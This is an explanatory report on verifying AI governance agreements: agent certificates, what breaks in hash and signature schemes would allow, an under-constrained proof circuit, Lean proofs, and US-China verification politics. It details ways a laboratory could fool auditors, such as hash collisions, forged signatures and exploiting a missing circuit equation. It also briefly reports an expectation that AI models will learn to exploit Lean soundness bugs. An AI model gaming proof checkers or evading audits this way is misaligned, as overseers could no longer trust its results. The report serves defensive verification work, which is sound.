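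Signed identities can help establish who is behind an agent. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that links an agent's public key to its model, a hash of its tool list and the person or organisation responsible for it. If the agent gains a web browser, for example, the hash no longer matches and the certificate stops working until somebody approves the change. An agent cannot give the helpers it creates more authority than it has itself. A basic check takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

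This is stricter than common practice. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents now pass tasks and login credentials to one another through chains that companies rarely verify cryptographically.

Zhou's certificate is only a signed claim about which model the agent runs. To check it, a verifier must either use hardware attestation or replay a random sample of the agent's work. The odds of catching a cheat by replaying a sample are the same as when auditors draw records from a log. Replays are less useful for models whose answers vary widely from run to run. For tools with secret code, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier could change the code without invalidating the certificate.

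Zhou also proposes that agents sign a shared log of their interactions. The log would help investigators trace a harmful instruction to where it entered the system, but it would not show whether an instruction was safe to follow.

Even a perfect certificate cannot show that two agents are independent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a swarm of individually valid identities among the threats to such systems. An agreement could give each operator one vote, however many agents it runs, but one company could register several operators. Separately owned operators could also all use the same model. To check for both problems, auditors would have to investigate who owns each operator and test whether the operators' models make the same mistakes.

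## What happens if the cryptography itself is broken?

Even a committee of honest and independent members needs signatures that outsiders cannot forge. Signatures, like nearly everything else in these protocols, depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two large primes that were multiplied to produce a given number. Elliptic-curve schemes rely on the difficulty of recovering a secret number from two points on a curve, and some also use pairings, an operation that combines points. Lattice schemes rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions.

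| Mathematics | Where the protocols use it | What a practical break would allow | Would old records survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash functions | Merkle roots, commitments, proofs such as FlashProve's | Two records behind one hash, and false proofs | Mostly, if they predate the break |
| RSA and elliptic curves | Most signed roots and attestation reports | Forged signatures with any date, and decryption of recorded traffic | Only with separate evidence of their date |
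| Pairings | The drand beacon, some short zero-knowledge proofs | Prediction of future random values, and false proofs | Past draws would, but undated proofs would not |
| Lattices | The main post-quantum standards | The same as for RSA and elliptic curves | Only with separate evidence of their date |

### What a break would allow

Suppose a laboratory can find collisions in the hash function behind its log. In March it could prepare an honest record and a false one with the same hash, publish the log's root hash, and in June show the auditor whichever record suits it. If the laboratory learns to find collisions only in April, it would have to falsify the March log by finding a second record that matches a hash already published, which is much harder. The 2017 attack on SHA-1 produced collisions but could not do this.

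FlashProve's Merkle trees use the BLAKE2b hash function, according to Solberg. A provider that could find BLAKE2b collisions might open one place in the tree to two different values and so defend a false claim about its model.

A break in a signature scheme would do more damage to old records. If someone learned in 2028 how to calculate private keys from public ones, they could sign a false root and date it 2026. The London auditor might still have the original root, but could not prove to anyone else that it was the real one. Two conflicting roots signed with a laboratory's key would also no longer prove that the laboratory had cheated, because it could blame a forger.

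The same break would let an attacker calculate a chip maker's private root key and forge attestation reports without touching a server. If licences for AI chips used the broken scheme, anyone with the method could forge licences to keep any chip running, but not to stop one.

A laboratory that had drand's private key could calculate tomorrow's random value today and put its false records in positions that the auditor would not draw. Some delay functions would also fail. One common type repeatedly squares a number modulo the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can skip most of the work.

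### The findings of December 2026

AI models found several weaknesses in cryptography during 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that independent researchers called the attack completely impractical, because the quantum computer would need more atoms than exist in the observable universe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic still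 lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

A separate and more serious set of findings became public two days later, on 2 December. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies confirmed that US AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and "valid", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action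 on AI encryption threat*.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Both have brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier.

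Newspapers have reported two details that are not in the official statements. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (6 December 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing, and their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

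Anyone designing checks on AI laboratories now has to allow for a laboratory under inspection being the first to know of a cryptographic break. OpenAI and Anthropic promptly reported their discoveries to the US government, but a laboratory that kept one secret could forge signatures that its auditors still trusted. A Chinese laboratory also has no way to find out what American companies have told the US government.

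One precaution is to sign everything twice, using schemes based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. The researchers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers recommended combining schemes in this way and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace any one scheme. Auditors would have to insist on both signatures, because otherwise a forger could drop one and break only the other.

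AI may eventually break every public-key scheme in use except those built from hashes. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green mentioning a hypothetical world called Minicrypt, where roughly this is true. Many of the tools for overseeing AI could still work there. Merkle logs need only hashes, and engineers can also build signatures, coin tosses and zero-knowledge proofs from them. The main loss would be secret communication between parties who had never met. An auditor could no longer send confidential questions to a distant server by encrypting them with its public key, and the two laboratories would have to exchange secret keys in person.

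### Why chips are harder to change than software

A company can usually replace a signature scheme in its software by sending out an update. With chips, however, the factory often builds the public key used to check firmware permanently into the circuits. This normally protects the chip, since an attacker cannot swap the key, but it also ties the chip to one signature scheme.

New firmware may support a better signature scheme, but the chip still verifies that firmware with the old one. Anyone who could forge the old signature could install firmware that reports false measurements, and then sign those reports with the newest post-quantum scheme. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports the NSA's 2 December warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could require "costly hardware replacement". MeriTalk's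 *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* says the agency also advises leaving enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

Earlier NSA slides gave a lead time of up to a decade for such hardware, which is long compared with the official deadlines. NIST's October 2026 plan, described in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, would discourage the vulnerable public-key schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. NIST noted that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. On 3 December it promised a faster timetable but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

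For firmware, the NSA recommends LMS and XMSS, two signature schemes built only from hashes. Each private key can make a limited number of signatures, and the signer has to keep count, because using the same part of the key twice can let others forge signatures. The schemes suit firmware, which a vendor signs only occasionally, but not the two billion chip licences a day in Petrie's calculation. At that rate, the largest standard LMS key with a single tree, which can make about 33 million signatures, would run out in 24 minutes.

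Lattice signatures have no such limit, but they are long. A signature under ML-DSA-87, the version the NSA approves, takes 4,627 bytes, so two billion signatures a day would take about 9 terabytes. Splitting a lattice key among several signers is also harder than splitting an elliptic-curve key.

Random beacons such as drand cannot simply switch to a post-quantum signature standard, because they need each round to have only one valid signature and the standards allow many for the same message. The organisations running the beacon could instead commit to random numbers with hashes and distribute secret shares of them in advance, as in a coin toss with an honest majority, though this takes more messages.

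Logs need the smallest change. The NSA approves the hash functions SHA-384 and SHA-512 for general use (Stern, 2026). With SHA-384, the Merkle proof for one record in a log of a million would grow from 640 bytes to 960.

For AI chips already in use, an agreement could rely more on equipment outside the chip, such as network taps, which inspectors can replace. For new chips, the two sides would have to agree on the signature scheme before the factory made them.

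### Dating old records again

The parties can protect old signatures if they act before anyone can forge them. Suppose a laboratory signs a root in 2026 with an elliptic-curve scheme. In 2027 the auditors hash the root and its signature together, sign the hash with a post-quantum scheme and publish it in a newspaper. If the old scheme fails in 2030, a reader can still confirm that the signature existed in 2027, when nobody could have forged it. The auditors repeat the procedure whenever the newer scheme starts to look weak.

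If the hash function is the weak part, dating the old root again is not enough, because two different logs might produce the same root. The auditors need a new hash of every record. That is easy for a million lines of 200 bytes each, but harder for the evidence from a training run. Reading the 81 terabytes that hold the last 100 steps of Peigné and colleagues' example run would take about 22 hours at a gigabyte a second. If the laboratory has deleted the data, nobody can hash it again. An IETF standard from 2007 describes both how to date the root again and how to rehash the records.

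Renewing signatures helps only if it happens before anyone can forge the old ones, and the date of the break may be secret. If a laboratory could already forge signatures in 2026 and told nobody, renewal in 2027 does not help. Copies that several auditors made at the time would then be better evidence than any signature.

Such renewal cannot protect secrets, because an attacker who records encrypted traffic today can keep it until a way to read it appears. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the NSA as writing that adversaries are already doing this. An auditor's test questions might be useless by then, but a description of a training method, or the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, might still be useful to the attacker.

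### Proofs with a missing rule

A proof system can also accept false statements even when its mathematics is sound. To prove something about a computation, engineers translate the computation into a set of equations called a circuit. The proof shows only that the prover knows numbers that satisfy every equation. If the engineers leave out a necessary equation, the circuit is under-constrained, and numbers that describe an impossible computation may satisfy the equations that remain.

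Suppose a laboratory must prove that a job used fewer than 16,000 GPU-hours without revealing the exact figure. One way to do this is to prove that the number of whole thousands fits in four binary digits, since the largest four-digit binary number is 15.

```
honest     13 = 1×1 + 2×0 + 4×1 + 8×1
cheating   20 = 1×0 + 2×0 + 4×1 + 8×2
```

The second line gives the right total, but one of its "binary" digits is a 2. The circuit needs another equation for each digit, digit × (digit − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Without it, the laboratory can prove that 20 is less than 16. Ordinary tests may never reveal the omission, because software that follows the protocol always fills in a 0 or a 1.

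The cryptocurrency Zcash had a flaw of this kind in Orchard, a system that hides the details of payments. According to Axiom, a company that works on zero-knowledge proofs, a missing equation in the check against double spending could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. The flaw went unnoticed through four years of testing and audits, until a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models. Zcash disclosed it in June 2026, when all its coins together were worth $8 billion.

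In an AI agreement, such a flaw could be hard to investigate afterwards. A zero-knowledge proof hides the laboratory's private inputs, so the auditor cannot tell from old proofs whether the laboratory exploited the flaw. Drawing more samples would not help, because every proof would have the same flaw. The laboratory would have to prove its old statements again with the corrected circuit, which is possible only if it has kept the data.

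### What a machine-checked proof covers

One way to find missing rules is to write a protocol and its security proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of the proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol accepts honest proofs, that a cheating prover has almost no chance of passing, and that the proofs hide the model's weights.

They also wrote two verifiers. The one in Lean is slow, but a theorem guarantees that it accepts only statements covered by the security proof. The other, written in C++, is for everyday use. Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test proof. That is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct, but a cheat would look for a case the tests missed. For important results, an auditor could also run the Lean verifier.

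People still have to check that the Lean protocol matches the published paper and the code that runs. Anthropic does not promise that all three agree, but it provides a visual tool to help reviewers read the Lean statements. The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. A mistake in it could leak the laboratory's weights, but it could not deceive the auditor, because a correct verifier would still reject false claims.

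Small differences between a design and its implementation can matter. *Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA* describes a hash-based method for checking that a blockchain's data is available. The design already had a pen-and-paper security proof, but the developers had replaced one exact check with a random one to save work. The paper reports a new proof in Lean that covers the random check.

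A Lean proof is also only as reliable as its assumptions. SP1 is a system for proving that a program ran correctly, and an Ethereum Foundation review of its Lean proofs found four axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If even one axiom contradicts the rest, Lean will accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Song's FlashProve-Next makes its assumptions explicit by labelling each claim as, for example, proved in Lean, assumed, measured or still open. One of the open items is a proof that the newest version of his system hides the provider's secrets.

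AI makes such proofs much easier to write. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how Claude formalised the main theorems from thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. The result was strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but Dalal does not consider it a substitute for thorough expert review.

Lean can have bugs that let it accept an invalid proof, and OpenAI has reported some to Lean's developers. One of the two people making a bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects AI models trained on Lean problems to learn to exploit such bugs, as models have learned to cheat in other kinds of training. An auditor who received a Lean proof from a laboratory's model could run it through a second, independently written checker, but would still have to read the theorem to check that it was the right one.

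## Would rival companies and states accept such checks?

Even when a computer can check a proof, people have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to rely on. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact between the two countries doesn't require trust, only enough confidence on each side that the other is constrained too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification that could provide that confidence. Three use equipment, with cryptography to protect the records, and three rely on people.

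| Layer | What it would do | Role of cryptography | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Log what the chips run | Attestation and signed logs | Nobody may trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Record the data passing between chips | Hashes of the traffic | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Compare power use with the declared work | Commitments to the records that inspectors rerun | Technical problems remain unsolved |
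| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | None needed | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | None needed | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence through agents, hacking and intercepted messages | None needed | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each complete layer could verify compliance alone, but Baker and colleagues want several because the layers have different weaknesses. If each layer had a 30% chance of missing a violation, six independent layers would all miss it 0.07% of the time. If a loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so that those two always failed together, the figure would rise to 0.24%.

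False alarms also add up across layers. If each layer produces a false accusation against an honest laboratory once every 20 years on average, the laboratory has about a 26% chance of facing at least one in any given year.

The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors already do.

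### Lessons from nuclear inspections

According to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), people who design AI agreements often borrow from two nuclear systems without distinguishing them. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of checks inside a country, which aims to detect in time whether anyone is diverting civilian nuclear material that could go into weapons. The other is arms-control treaties, which let countries check each other.

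Under an AI agreement, the American and Chinese governments might each have to control their own companies and then convince the other that they had done so. *How to Catch a GPU* does not analyse the second step.

Arms-control checks vary widely in how much access they require. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors had a matching post in Utah. The 1996 treaty to ban all nuclear tests has a network of sensors to detect explosions from a distance.

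Some of the technical work began long before the treaties that used it. The US research agency ARPA started Project Vela in 1959 to develop ways of detecting nuclear explosions. Its first satellites went up in October 1963, a week after a partial test ban took effect.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. These Joint Verification Experiments helped settle a dispute about how to check a limit on the size of tests, and the 1974 treaty that set the limit came into force in 1990. AI laboratories could similarly let a rival's engineers test a tap on a small cluster that held no secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification research as a suitable area for such cooperation.

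Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although technology also set limits. They expect the same for AI.

### Assurance against secrecy

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors needed to visit suspicious sites, but they could also use each visit to spy.

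Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security site War on the Rocks, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

Daley argues that AI makes this conflict harder to resolve. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size. To check compliance, a monitor might want to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

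Inspectors can tell a violation from legitimate work more easily with some technologies than with others. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two, because they are easy to see but may serve customers, researchers and the military at once.

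Even very limited reports can leak information. If an auditor receives only the word "match" after each check, the timing may still show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine this timing data with satellite images and job advertisements, or store it until better AI can extract more from it. The monitored country would then want to reveal less, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use the added uncertainty to demand more inspections.

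Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and that the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's network taps meet part of this requirement, because the laboratory can check what they send out. Reporting on a fixed schedule would also hide some of the timing. But Daley considers it a conjecture that such filtering could work against a hostile state.

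He also assumes that both sides want early warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a small lead to bring it lasting dominance would have little reason to give that warning, however well the filter protected its secrets.

### When leaders ignore the evidence

Somebody still has to decide whether a suspicious reading is a glitch or a secret training run, and that person may want to believe it is a glitch. Plan A says it could fail if regulators defer to companies, or if leaders underestimate a risk because they want to go ahead. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only detection and leaves open what response would deter a violator.

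The INF Treaty shows that accusing a state of cheating may achieve little. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the dispute ended five years later when the United States left the treaty.

Cryptography can make some breaches harder to excuse. Two conflicting roots validly signed with the same key are hard to explain away, whereas a high power reading or a doubtful label in a compute ledger leaves much to dispute. In Daley's example, the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond. This makes a breach harder to ignore, but a government may still hold back if the agreed response, such as a joint halt of AI chips, would hurt it too.

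### Fears of surveillance

Critics also object that a working system that shows governments how companies use their computers could help those governments steal trade secrets or watch political opponents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes rules on computing power for general-purpose AI as contentious because they could affect privacy, innovation, competition and the distribution of power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that people could use verification methods to do harm, and that research on these methods could teach cheats what to avoid.

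Baker and colleagues share some of these concerns. For example, they note that better lie detectors would make staff interviews more useful, but that governments could abuse them. They propose monitoring only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and requiring several parties to approve before anyone uses a monitoring device to enforce a rule.

That limit on size would protect most users, but it also rules out some agreements. The treaty proposed by MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets its strict threshold at 10²⁴ operations. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100 chips could reach that in about five weeks. Enforcing this threshold would mean watching much smaller operators than Baker and colleagues have in mind.

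*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests monitoring only military AI, which might be less controversial. But if the same data centre also serves civilian customers, inspectors would have to look at the civilian work to confirm that it was civilian.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After a summit in late September 2026, they planned to continue a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in the article, thinks this may be close to the most the relationship can support.

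In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

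A vague promise is hard to verify with any technology. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that in 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon failed. Kimmel also doubts that a hotline will be enough. When an American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart about a spy balloon in 2023, the Chinese military didn't connect the call.

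*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, has Chinese and Western authors. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. "Humans stay in charge" would have to become a statement about, say, which systems can release a weapon without a signed order from an officer.

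Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They acknowledge that the tools vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

Some Chinese experts support technical checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, Dong recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. She adds that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

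Chinese officials worry more about how the United States would use an agreement. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's rise. Kimmel compares AI with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building up to parity before negotiating limits. A country that is behind may also prefer not to declare exactly how few chips it has.

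American proposals can reinforce this suspicion. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends research on verification so that the United States and China can make targeted agreements. In the same recommendations, it calls for tighter export controls, which it says could widen the American lead over China in AI computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold.

A larger lead might not make Americans feel secure enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the decision to slow down depends more on perceived threats than on measured capabilities. If so, an accurate count of China's chips would help only after American leaders had decided what count they could accept.

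The National Institute for Public Policy rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so treating it as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error. But governments can count chips, and most of the proposed checks rely on that. The objection grows stronger over time, because better algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same number of chips.

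### How soon could the checks be ready?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is among the more optimistic assessments, even though it makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware. The initiative's researchers also think that checks on AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

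According to the Institute for Progress, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification by some optimistic measures. Most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes. The institute therefore expects that a reliable agreement today would need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres.

Its main recommendation is that government, companies and philanthropists form a consortium to pay for prototypes and provide test hardware. One AI rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. It also proposes a contest in which each team receives a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without detection, or for proving that another team had broken one. The final step would be a pilot data centre where all the checks ran together while intelligence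 agencies tried to defeat them.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Some public money already funds testing, including the attempts to defeat Lucid Computing's checks.

The published timelines describe very different goals:

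| What would be ready | When | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) | After relatively little preparation | Staff know about violations and will reveal them |
| Monitoring equipment for Plan A (Astral Codex Ten) | One to two years | Both governments already want a deal |
| Checks on AI work in data centres (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) | A few years from 2025 | Serious effort and major investment |
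| Prototype of zero-knowledge proofs for large training runs (Peigné and colleagues) | Mid-2029 | Nobody finds a fundamental obstacle |
| Controls built into most AI chips (Ansari) | Late 2031 to early 2034 | Chip makers began work in April 2026 |

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider what checks the United States could put in place within about a year. The checks cover where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. The US government, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. The checks would test compliance with American rules, so they need no treaty, but they could help to monitor one later.

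Several of these dates are too late for the agreements that need them. Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown starts in January 2027, when inspectors would have to rely mostly on people and company records. Negotiations could take longer than the engineering. Talks on a complete nuclear test ban began in 1958, and the treaty was not ready until 1996.

### Checks without a treaty

A company can adopt some checks without waiting for its rivals. For example, it could prove which model gave an answer without having to reveal anything about its other work. Such proofs could reassure customers and the evaluators who tested that model.

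Chip makers could also gain. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how customers used the chips, narrower rules might protect national security while allowing more sales. In return, NVIDIA would have to accept some monitoring of its products, though this wouldn't require the remote off-switch it opposes.

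Companies may also want checks on one another when a safety measure is worthwhile only if everyone adopts it. The Institute for Progress gives the example of training models without research on how to make viruses more dangerous. A company that did this alone might fall behind, but several could agree to it if each could prove what it had left out. No existing method can reliably detect a few forbidden documents in a large training run, so such proofs would need a technical advance.

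Two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to a simpler check, in which they would stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This would have required little new technology, because each company could already use the other's public models.

Voluntary reporting tends to be patchy. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any of their releases over the past year, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in The Korea Times. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

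Commercial demand probably won't fund everything an agreement needs. The Institute for Progress says much of the required research has no clear commercial potential. Customers may pay for proof that the right model answered their questions, but they have little reason to pay for proof that the provider isn't secretly training another one.
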